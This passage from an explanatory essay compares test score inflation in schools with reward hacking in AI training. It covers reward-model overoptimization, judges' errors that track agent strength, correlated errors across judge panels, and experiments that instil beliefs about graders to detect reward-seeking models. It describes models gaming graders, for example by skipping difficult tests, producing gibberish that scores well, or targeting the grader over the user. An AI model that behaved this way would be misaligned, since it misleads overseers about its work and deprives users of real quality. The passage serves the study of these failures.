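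If four responses get rewards of 7, 7, 7 and 9, their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Rewards of 7, 7, 7 and 7.2 give exactly the same advantages, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. If the 9 went to a better response and the 7.2 to one that only sounded more confident, training reinforces both equally.

### What the simple model leaves out

In this model, selecting harder never reduces quality on average. That depends on three assumptions which real training can violate.

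The first is that the irrelevant part is normally distributed, so very large errors almost never occur. Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values much more often, and a rare exploit that adds a lot to the score has a similar effect. Suppose one response in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 10 points to its score, whatever its quality, and everything else is as in the first row of the table. The highest-scoring of 10 responses then has an average quality of 0.98 and the highest-scoring of 100 has 1.45, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 has only 0.88. With 1,000 responses, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the bug, and a response that does so gets the top score even if it is mediocre.

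The second assumption is that the two parts are independent. They may instead trade off, for example if a response of limited length spends words on reassuring the judge that it could have spent on substance. The share of the gain that comes from quality is then

(quality variance + covariance) / score variance

Suppose quality and the irrelevant part have a correlation of −0.5. Early in training, when quality has a variance of 0.64 and the irrelevant part 0.36, picking the best of 100 by score still raises quality by 1.39. If the quality variance later falls to 0.04 and nothing else changes, the covariance is −0.06, which is larger in magnitude than the quality variance. Picking the best of 100 then raises the score by 1.33 but lowers quality by 0.09, so training on the score makes the model worse.

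The third assumption is that all the responses come from one fixed population. Best-of-N selection can only choose among responses the model already writes, whereas training changes what the model writes, and the next round of selection draws on the changed responses. An exploit once too rare to matter can become common, and the model can produce responses unlike any that the developers used to check the grader. In an extreme case, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that a top-ranked reward model gave random text low scores, but that a model trained against it could learn to produce gibberish that outscored good answers.

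### If every response exploits the grader

A more basic objection to the term "irrelevant variance" is that variance measures differences within a population. Suppose training teaches a model to sound confident in every response, and the judge adds two points each time. Tone then contributes no variance, although every score is two points too high. The leaked exam question that gave every student five extra points had the same effect. The term therefore seems not to apply when exploitation is at its worst.

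Exploitation is also hard to undo by further training with the same grader when every response does it in the same way. GRPO compares each response's score with the group average, so if four responses all score 9, including 2 points each for a confident tone, it neither encourages nor discourages any of them. If one response drops the confident tone and scores 7 while the others still score 9, GRPO discourages it.

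One reply is that the population is too narrow. If the developers pool equal numbers of responses from before and after training, half have a tone bonus of zero and half have a bonus of two, which gives a variance of 1. This irrelevant variance is between versions of the model instead of between responses from one version. The term still applies, but the developers can't tell from the pooled scores alone whether the new version scores two points higher because of its tone or because its quality improved.

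Variance is the right quantity for predicting what selection will favor next. Judging how much of the past improvement was real means looking at the change in the average, which requires a different kind of evidence that education researchers have been collecting for decades.

### Measuring score inflation

Score inflation is a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in the construct. It became a practical concern in the United States as states began to reward or penalize schools for their test results. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, argued that traditional validation approaches are inadequate for judging such gains, partly because they rely heavily on correlations between students' scores, and a uniform rise in scores leaves those correlations unchanged.

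Another reason is that testers often collect their evidence before much depends on the scores. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, write that the measurement field has sometimes treated accountability as a second stage, after a developer has validated a student's score and left others to justify using it to judge schools. Following Koretz and Laura Hamilton, they hold that evidence from low-stakes conditions can't support high-stakes use. The unintended consequences they list for schools and teachers include coaching, cheating and shifting teaching time toward what the test covers.

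The usual remedy is to compare the test with a second one, called an audit test, that covers similar material but gives schools little reason to prepare for it:

estimated inflation = average gain on the high-stakes test − average gain on the audit test

Both gains are usually measured in standard deviations because the two tests have different scales. If scores rise by 0.40 standard deviations on the state test and by 0.10 on the audit test, the estimated inflation is 0.30. The method compares averages, so it doesn't matter whether every student gained equally.

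Some of that difference may be harmless. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) distinguishes test-wise strategies, which raise scores without improving the skill, from preparation that makes students familiar with the format and less anxious. Such preparation can correct scores that used to be too low. The gain on the state test would then exceed the gain in skill, but the later scores would be more accurate than the earlier ones.

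### The Kentucky evidence

The best-known example comes from Kentucky, which held schools accountable for their results on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). In 1994, state officials announced "dramatic improvement". According to Education Week (1994), the share of fourth-graders who were proficient in reading had risen from 7% to 12% in a year, and the share of twelfth-graders from 5% to 14%. Education commissioner Thomas Boysen called this a clear sign that the reforms were working.

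The psychometrician Daniel Koretz compared scores on KIRIS, the state test, with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students in each state and has much lower stakes for schools. He thought the two sets of scores should have moved roughly together. Education Week (2008) reports that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS from 1992 to 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP. Koretz concluded that the KIRIS gains were "bogus".

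The percentage of students rated proficient is a poor measure of the size of the KIRIS gains, because it depends on where the cutoff lies. If scores were normally distributed with a constant spread, the rise from 7% to 12% corresponds to a shift of about 0.30 standard deviations in one year. The same shift would have raised the figure from 50% to 62% if the cutoff had been at the median. For the twelfth-graders, the equivalent shift is about 0.56 standard deviations. These gains are large for a single year of school reform, which is a reason to look for another explanation.

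Koretz, Barron and colleagues surveyed Kentucky educators for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996). The educators credited their schools' initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

The later record is less clear. According to an analysis by Wise, Kentucky's average NAEP score in fourth-grade reading rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a statistically significant gain. But NAEP excluded 8.9% of students in 1998, up from 3.9% in 1994, mostly because of disabilities or limited English, and leaving out more low scorers would raise the average. Kentucky's children may have become better readers after 1994, but that wouldn't show that the earlier KIRIS gains were real.

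### What an audit test can show

Critics of the audit method say that a state test and a national test measure different things. The argument came up over Texas, where scores on the state's test, the TAAS, also rose faster than scores on NAEP. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* replied that it was hardly surprising for students to improve more on a test aligned with the state's curriculum than on a more generic one. A state that teaches more algebra and less geometry, and then tests algebra, will see larger gains on its own test without any trickery.

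Koretz answered a version of this argument in Education Week (2008). Even a test with exactly the right content will produce inflated scores if teachers neglect other material that matters for the conclusions people draw from the scores. KIRIS was based on state standards, and it produced some of the most serious inflation in the research literature. He also pointed out that scores become inflated only if the test is somewhat predictable in its content, format, style or scoring.

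Both sides have a point, and which is right about a given state depends on what people conclude from the scores. If Texas officials say only that students have mastered the state curriculum, NAEP is a poor check on that claim. If they say that children read better, the gains should carry over to another reasonable test of reading. A gap between the two tests is also not enough to identify the cause. Schools may have narrowed what they taught, which exploits construct underrepresentation, or coached students in the test's format, which exploits irrelevant easiness.

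More recent evidence suggests that the gap is common but usually much smaller than in Kentucky. Two studies, one of 26 states from 2003 to 2005 and one of four states in the 1990s, found that state scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.08 standard deviations over two years. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) used data from 2009 to 2024 and put the difference at about 0.05. It excluded pairs of years between which a state had changed its test or cutoffs, as well as the pandemic period from 2019 to 2022. A difference of 0.05 every two years would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation in a decade, though states often replace their tests before then.

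The study also shows why correlations can't establish whether state tests overstate progress. Reardon and colleagues estimate a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 between the two sets of trends, depending on the years and the assumptions about error. States that improved more on one test tended to improve more on the other, but state tests still overstated progress on average. Some of the overstatement may reflect real differences in what the tests cover, and the comparison doesn't separate these from coaching or cheating.

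### Reward-model overoptimization

The same comparison works for AI training. The reward used in training corresponds to the high-stakes test, and a separate measure of quality, not used in training, corresponds to the audit test. Gao and colleagues made this comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used one reward model in place of human judgment and trained others to imitate it. They then optimized responses against the imitations and checked the results with the original.

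*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) summarizes the finding that optimizing against a fixed reward model eventually lowers the true reward while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is worse than the kind of score inflation found in Kentucky, where reading scores on the audit test slipped only slightly. It is also worse than the simple model of selection predicts. When the parts of the score are independent and normally distributed, quality stops rising once its variance reaches zero, but it never falls. A fall requires something the model leaves out, such as a rare exploit that greatly raises the score or a trade-off between quality and the irrelevant part.

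In that study the audit was a reward model, so the result shows how an imitation differs from its original, and only indirectly how either differs from what people want. Li also cites work from 2025 in which people did the grading. In that work, training a model on human feedback could make human evaluators more likely to accept its wrong answers as correct.

### Judges whose errors depend on the model

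A developer may test whether a new version of a model is better than the last by having the same language-model judge score both. If the judge hasn't changed, the developer may assume that any difference in scores comes from the models. Li tested this assumption on coding agents, which are language models that use tools to work on programming tasks.

The agents came from 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project. Most used different language models inside the same simple program. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash) each read the problem description and the agent's code change, called a patch, and decided whether the patch solved the problem. Li compared their verdicts on 250 problems with the results of the projects' tests.

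For the typical agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted about 66% of the patches that failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. The rates varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's.

Li compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches on the same problem, because more capable agents might fail on different problems. The judges were still more likely to accept failed patches from agents that solved more problems overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. They accepted failed patches from the top half of agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the bottom half. Judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling correct patches from failed ones when the agent was stronger. When Li shuffled the verdicts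 among agents within each problem and test result, the correlation disappeared.

A similar pattern appeared in a collection of web-browsing tasks with expert labels. All 15 automatic evaluators accepted the strongest agent's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and accepted the weakest agent's failures less often. A later check with eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, gave the same result on the same 250 programming problems.

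Li describes this as an association and doesn't claim that greater capability causes the errors. There is mixed evidence for one possible explanation, that strong agents' failures are near misses and so harder to spot. Failures on tasks that other agents had solved fooled judges more on the web tasks but less on the programming problems. The tests are also imperfect, and some patches that fail them may be acceptable solutions.

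The effect on comparisons between versions was moderate. All three judges ranked the 35 agents in roughly the same order as the tests did. Li also chose 20 pairs of successive versions in advance and compared each pair using all three judges, for a total of 60 comparisons. The judges overstated the change from old to new by an average of 2.8 percentage points. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's scores indicated a clear improvement where the test results were inconclusive. For example, between a configuration with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a high-effort successor, the share of problems solved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests, but rose by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini and 9.6 according to GPT-6 Sol. No comparison showed a clear improvement on the judge's scores and a clear decline on the tests, or the reverse.

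Using the judge's error rates on the old version to correct the new version's score can make the comparison worse, as an invented example shows.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 50% | 50% |
| Correct patches accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Failed patches accepted | 40% | 50% |
| All patches accepted | 65% | 70% |

The two versions are equally good, but the judge accepts more of the new version's failures, so the new version appears to be 5 points better. The standard correction is

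estimated success rate = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

With the old version's error rates, the new version's estimated success rate is (70 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 60%. The correction doubles the error from 5 points to 10, because the subtraction removes only the old amount of false acceptance and the division magnifies what is left. In Li's data, applying the old version's error rates raised the average error of the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Changes in the judges' errors may not explain the whole increase, because the division also magnifies ordinary sampling error.

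Checking the judge on a fixed set of labeled responses wouldn't reveal the problem either. Developers use such sets to find out whether a judge has changed, for example after its provider updates it. Here the judge hasn't changed, so it will give the old responses the same verdicts while making new mistakes on the new ones.

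## When do grader errors favor a general policy of tracking the grader?

A model can exploit its graders with a fixed habit, such as always sounding confident. It can also learn a general policy of tracking the grader, in which it infers what the current grader rewards and acts accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, defines a "reward-seeker" as a model that targets the grader's judgments instead of the behavior its designers intended.

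Whether a fixed habit or a grader-tracking policy scores higher depends largely on whether different graders make the same mistakes. A fixed habit is like always choosing the longest option on a multiple-choice test, while a grader-tracking policy is like learning each test author's patterns.

### Shared and grader-specific error

A common defense against reward hacking is to average the scores of several graders, since a response that fools one of them may not fool the others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze how much protection this gives. In the simplest version of their model, each grader's error on a response has two parts:

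error of one grader = c + u

The shared error, c, is the same for every grader, and the grader-specific error, u, is different for each. Both vary from response to response and average zero, and they are independent of each other. If J graders score the same response, then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

Averaging scores from several graders reduces the grader-specific part of the error because one grader's overrating tends to offset another's underrating. It doesn't reduce the shared part, which is the same for every grader.

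| Graders | Shared part | Grader-specific part | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.130 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.103 |

Going from one grader to ten cuts the variance from 0.4 to 0.13. Another 90 graders cut it by only 0.027 more, and no number of graders can bring it below 0.1.

The same result follows from the correlation between two graders' errors, which is the shared part of one grader's error variance. Here that is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. A panel's effective size is the number of graders with unrelated errors that would give an equally accurate average:

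effective size = J / (1 + (J − 1) × correlation)

Ten graders with a correlation of 0.25 are equivalent to about 3.1 independent ones. However many graders the developers add, the effective number stays below 4, which is 1 divided by the correlation.

The shared error c contains only errors that differ between responses to the same prompt. Afrin and Shihab leave out constant offsets, which change every response's score equally and so don't affect which one scores highest.

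### What disagreement leaves out

Developers often treat agreement between graders as a sign that a score is correct. Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement by how far the graders' scores for a response spread around their average. Because c moves all the scores together, it has no effect on the spread, and the expected disagreement is

(J − 1) / J × Var(u)

For the ten graders in the example, that comes to 0.27. Suppose another panel of ten has the two variances reversed, 0.3 for shared error and 0.1 for grader-specific error. Its disagreement is only 0.09, but the variance of its average error is 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the first panel. Developers who preferred the panel that agreed more would choose the less accurate one.

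Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic can identify shared error from the graders' scores alone. Suppose every grader gives one response an 8 and another a 6. The first response may be better. Or both may deserve a 7, and the graders may all add a point for the first one's confident tone and take one off for the second one's hesitancy. The scores are the same in both cases, so any calculation based on them will give the same answer.

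Developers need either outside evidence about quality or an assumption about the structure of the errors. That assumption can sometimes come from logic. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of models contradictory claims, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, developers can tell that the models share an error without checking the arithmetic.

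This check puts a lower limit on how much error two models share. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their text outputs.

### How far a search can exploit the average

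Shared error matters more when someone searches for high-scoring responses. In the earlier best-of-100 example, the winner's score overstated its quality by 0.90 on average. Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit for this kind of overstatement when the graders' average score decides the winner:

expected overstatement ≤ √(2 × v × ln K)

K is the number of responses, and v is the variance of the average error if the errors are normally distributed. For other distributions, v is chosen so that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. The formula leaves out any constant offset for the prompt. The table shows its values for the example with variances of 0.1 and 0.3.

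| Responses searched | 1 grader | 10 graders | Unlimited graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.36 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 2.71 | 1.55 | 1.36 |

The limit grows slowly with the number of responses, rising by a factor of only about 1.4 from 100 responses to 10,000. But searching through more responses can still cancel the benefit of adding graders. The limit is the same for 10,000 responses and unlimited graders as for ten responses and one grader.

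The chosen response's quality also falls short of the best one's by at most twice the limit on average. These limits are often loose. In the best-of-100 example, the formula limits the overstatement to 1.82, about double the actual figure.

The formula doesn't cover heavy-tailed errors, such as the rare ten-point bug in the earlier example. It also gives no general guarantee for training. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that depend on earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero regardless of what the search has already found. Training tends to move a model toward responses that the graders overrate, which can violate that condition.

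### Why one outside measure isn't enough

Developers can estimate shared error by comparing the graders with an outside measure of quality, such as a stronger judge. But the judge also makes mistakes, and if it underrates a response by one point, every grader will seem to overrate that response by an extra point. The judge's error therefore looks exactly like error that the graders share, and if it is independent of theirs, it adds its variance to the estimate.

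Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two outside measures whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the graders' errors. The developers subtract each measure from the graders' average score and calculate the covariance of the two differences. The differences share only the graders' error, so their covariance estimates the variance of that error. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one outside measure that had an error variance of 1, and 0.623 with two measures.

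It is hard to find two measures with unrelated errors. An exact check of a mathematical answer and a language-model judge may have unrelated errors, but two similar language models probably don't. If an outside measure overrates confident prose as much as the graders do, subtracting it hides the error the developers are looking for.

Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that could serve as outside measures of quality. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematical word problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation suggests that at least one model measured quality poorly on the open-ended prompts, which have no answer key to use instead.

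### The experiments

Afrin and Shihab first checked their limits in simulations with 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of responses. No average exceeded its limit. The largest overstatement was 56% of what the formula allowed, and the largest loss of quality was 12%. These simulations used normally distributed errors, so they test the mathematics but not whether it fits real judges.

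A test with real judges used all 31 possible panels formed from five reward models. A small language model wrote up to 32 answers to each of 320 mathematical word problems, and an exact check determined which were correct. The panel of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the chosen answer's quality by 0.107 less on the study's common scale.

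The benefit was real but small. With all five judges and 32 answers to choose from, picking the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer to 10% of the test problems, although the model had written at least one correct answer to about 37%. None of five other selection rules, including taking the lowest score and weighting the judges by how their errors covary, beat the plain average by more than chance could explain. Only 3% of the model's answers were correct, so these results may not hold for stronger models.

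An earlier comparison by Afrin and Shihab suggests why adding judges helped so little. Four reward models from three families together had an effective size of only about 1.5, measured against another reward model.

Two further experiments were inconclusive. Afrin and Shihab derived a guaranteed limit that developers could calculate from two outside measures, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be useful in any of the 855 cases they tried. They estimate that it would take about 100,000 pairs to get a useful one. They also trained models on preference data from prompts that the judges disagreed about. Over three training runs, a separate judge scored these models 0.023 higher than models trained on random prompts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069.

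### How correlated are judges' errors?

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 models. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

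Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges of the others, marking an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

A majority vote doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

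Other studies calculate the effective size of a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on choices between two responses.

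| Panel | Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective size | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues: open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues: frontier and open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

The ceiling is 1 divided by the correlation, and it assumes that any new judges would be as correlated as the existing ones.

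In Kohli's study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with the 94% that independent judges would have achieved. Judges may tend to fail together on difficult items, but difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall when Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, or 14% with finer groups. This measure would miss any items that are hard for language models but easy for people.

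The judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in Hossain and colleagues' study were right 91% to 93% of the time, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. This result comes from 400 pairs of responses, so each judge made only about 30 errors. Wrong labels in the benchmark would also make accurate judges seem to fail together, and they would explain a larger share of the apparent errors when the judges are more accurate.

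The frontier judges' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the weaker open-weight judges, so combining the two groups raised the effective size. The mixed panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate (91.5%) than the three frontier judges' majority vote (93.3%).

A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues reversed the labels on some pairs so that a group of judges prone to favor a response because of its position would be wrong together. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority's decisions became less reliable.

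Judges with different designs may share errors too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. On ratings such as the quality of an essay or a reply, they checked whether three ordinary language-model judges repeated each decision model's most confident errors. For Jev, 96.0% of the judges' verdicts repeated the error, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

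The expected figures already allow for every judge being too harsh or every judge being too lenient, so shared severity doesn't explain the gap. But some of the errors may be matters of opinion. When several people had rated the same item, they disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the judges may also have lacked rating conventions that the people knew, or picked up similar tendencies in training, but their data can't separate these explanations.

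Choosing judges from different families may help less than their lower correlation suggests. Gorbett and colleagues show that the chance of two judges both accepting a false claim is

p₁p₂ + correlation × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims. If both rates are 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 4.2%.

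Gorbett and colleagues measured this drop in correlation using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, joint errors were 9.8% for pairs of models from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second type, they were 8.4% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families.

These studies mostly measure errors on ordinary questions and responses, and a model can't necessarily exploit a shared error widely. The correlation would rise if every judge had the same wrong belief about one point of Colombian law, and it would also rise if every judge overrated confidence. A model could gain from the wrong belief only when that point came up, but it could gain from sounding confident on almost any question.

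### Three cases

Afrin and Shihab analyze how well a panel scores responses. Extending their analysis to what a model will learn requires a distinction they don't make, between grader-specific errors that are predictable from the context in which the model is working and those that aren't.

Suppose all responses are equally good, and each goes to one grader. The grader adds a point for the tone it prefers and subtracts one for the opposite tone. A neutral tone doesn't change the score. In the first row of the table, every grader prefers confidence. In the other rows, half prefer confidence and half prefer caution. Working out which tone the grader prefers lowers the model's score by 0.2 points, perhaps because it leaves less effort for the task.

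| Grader errors | Neutral tone | Always confident | Tracks the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all graders | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Different, and predictable from context | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Different, and unpredictable | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

When all the graders prefer confident answers, a fixed habit of sounding confident scores highest, and identifying the grader adds nothing. Tracking the grader scores highest when preferences differ predictably, for example when the instructions reveal that a cautious reviewer grades medical questions and a judge who likes confidence grades the rest. When preferences differ unpredictably, the confident habit gains as often as it loses, and trying to track the grader wastes effort.

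Most real cases will fall somewhere in between. If a share s of the graders prefers confidence and the model guesses the present grader's preference correctly with probability a, the average payoffs are

fixed habit = 2s − 1

tracking = 2a − 1 − 0.2

Tracking therefore does better than the fixed habit only if a exceeds s by more than 0.1. If 75% of the graders prefer confidence, the model has to guess right more than 85% of the time. If 90% do, a model that always guesses right only does as well as the fixed habit.

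Developers can't tell from the amount of disagreement among graders whether tracking will be rewarded. The graders in the last two rows of the table have the same mixture of preferences, and therefore the same Var(u), but the rows differ in what the model knows about its grader. Averaging all the graders' scores for every response would remove the reward for tracking in the second row, because the preferences would cancel out, but would change nothing in the first row.

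The last row also holds only if the model can't memorize. If training repeats the same tasks with the same graders, a model can learn which tone earned more reward on each task without learning why. That would raise its reward in training but wouldn't help it on new tasks.

### Is "do what graders like" the simplest rule?

There is an argument that shared errors can still favor tracking the grader. Its premise is that training strengthens whatever patterns in a model lead to rewarded behavior. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a widely applicable pattern gets strengthened in more situations than a narrow one. A model has no ready-made habit for an unfamiliar task, but it may be able to work out what would score well. If that reasoning leads to a high score, training strengthens it. The essay compares this with how language models learn general patterns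 in text instead of memorizing each passage.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also argues that a model that seeks reward is simpler than one with many narrow habits, because it needs only a single goal for every context rather than a separate habit for each kind of situation.

This argument depends on differences between tasks, which the three cases leave out. All graders might accept programs that store the expected answers, overrate essays that sound confident, and give credit for invented citations in research summaries. Their errors would then be shared, but each kind of task would reward a different habit. The grading experiment by Jadhav, Danve and Shaw is a small example, since informal language lowered marks for essays but hardly lowered them for programming.

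Suppose the right habit earns 1 point on each kind of task it fits and nothing on others, while tracking the grader earns 0.8 on every kind. Tracking then earns more whenever the model lacks a habit for more than 20% of its tasks. This is likely early in training, when the model has few habits. Later the model has habits for more of its tasks and tracking loses its advantage, unless the developers keep adding new kinds of task. Like the payoff table, this calculation is an extrapolation, and it assumes the model can already guess what graders reward on unfamiliar tasks.

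Both arguments imply that tracking the grader earns more reward than a fixed habit only if the behavior that earns reward varies and the model can predict how. In the payoff table the variation comes from the graders, and in the argument from simplicity it comes from the tasks. The correlations between judges suggest that the same habits will often still earn reward when one judge replaces another, but they are little evidence about whether a habit that works on essays also works on code.

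The main disagreement is over how many habits a model would need. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* concedes that a few may be enough, because developers might use only a handful of kinds of reward function, such as one reward model and some test cases. A model with one motivation for each kind might then earn the maximum reward. Habits are also quicker to apply than reasoning about the grader. Redwood Research likewise considers it far from certain that training will produce reward-seeking models.

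Simplicity can favor either a narrow rule or a general policy of tracking the grader. "Sound confident" is a simpler rule than "do what graders like", which requires some knowledge of graders. But a language model has already read a great deal about how people judge work, so it may need little additional learning to use that knowledge.

Rewards alone may not show whether a model has learned a fixed habit or a general policy of tracking the grader. If all its graders prefer confidence, both kinds of model will give confident answers. They will behave differently only when the grader changes, or when the model that tracks the grader believes it has changed.

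## Do trained models track their graders?

Some do, at least before safety training, the later stage that trains a model to be honest and avoid harm. In a July 2026 experiment, researchers changed what unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 believed about their grader, and this changed how the models wrote code and how often they broke a promise. Researchers know much less about released models.

### A trick or a policy?

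A coding model might earn high rewards by adding a line that skips difficult tests. It might do this every time out of habit, or because it has worked out that its grader counts only failed tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the habitual case as an example of reward hacking without reward-seeking, because the model doesn't need to reason about the reward. A reward-seeking model may never hack, because it will write good code if it expects the grader to catch bad code.

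| | Doesn't track the grader | Tracks the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the reward | Always skips difficult tests | Skips tests because it expects the grader not to notice |
| Doesn't hack the reward | Writes good code because the user needs it | Writes good code because it expects the grader to check |

As long as the grader stays the same, the two models in each row earn the same reward.

Response-process evidence is test theorists' term for evidence of how people arrive at their answers. Rogers and Bateson collected it by having students think aloud while answering flawed questions. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, looks like an imperfect equivalent, because a model can act on what it has learned about its grader without mentioning it. The written reasoning also often doesn't lead clearly to what the model does.

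A teacher could get around this problem with an experiment, telling half a class that the examiner likes long answers and the other half that the examiner likes short ones. If the first half then writes more, those students are tracking the examiner, whatever they say about their methods. A student who relies only on grammatical clues would write the same answer either way.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

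*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports an experiment of this kind on language models. The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treated a false claim about the grader as fact. They did this rather than state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognize a test. In this work, a belief is a claim that a model has absorbed through this training and can act on.

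The claims concerned three matters of Python style with no right answer: whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or a longer loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should recover from errors or stop. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on it, because otherwise the trained model could have just imitated an example.

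In early trials, the researchers gave each model only one authority's preference at a time, which made the results useless. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favored comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aims only to help its users might look like a reward-seeker because it learned that graders reward comprehensions and inferred that users like them too.

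The solution is to give the grader and users opposite preferences. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The table shows how three kinds of model should respond.

| Model | Gap if the documents give only the grader's preference | Gap if users prefer the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the grader | Positive | Positive |
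| Serves users, but infers their wishes from the grader's | Positive | Negative |
| Has a fixed style | Zero | Zero |

The gap is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops

The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, against an invented EU regulation that should carry little weight in a coding task. They used about 4,600 documents for each authority and preference, and matched the amount of text so that neither side had more influence on the training.

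Some results use the log-odds of each rate p, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a style that a model already uses 95% of the time has little room to become more common. On this scale, a rise from 95% to 97% is slightly larger than one from 50% to 60%.

### What the experiment found

The researchers first tried the method on models whose preferences they had set themselves. They fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version favored the grader over users by 81 percentage points.

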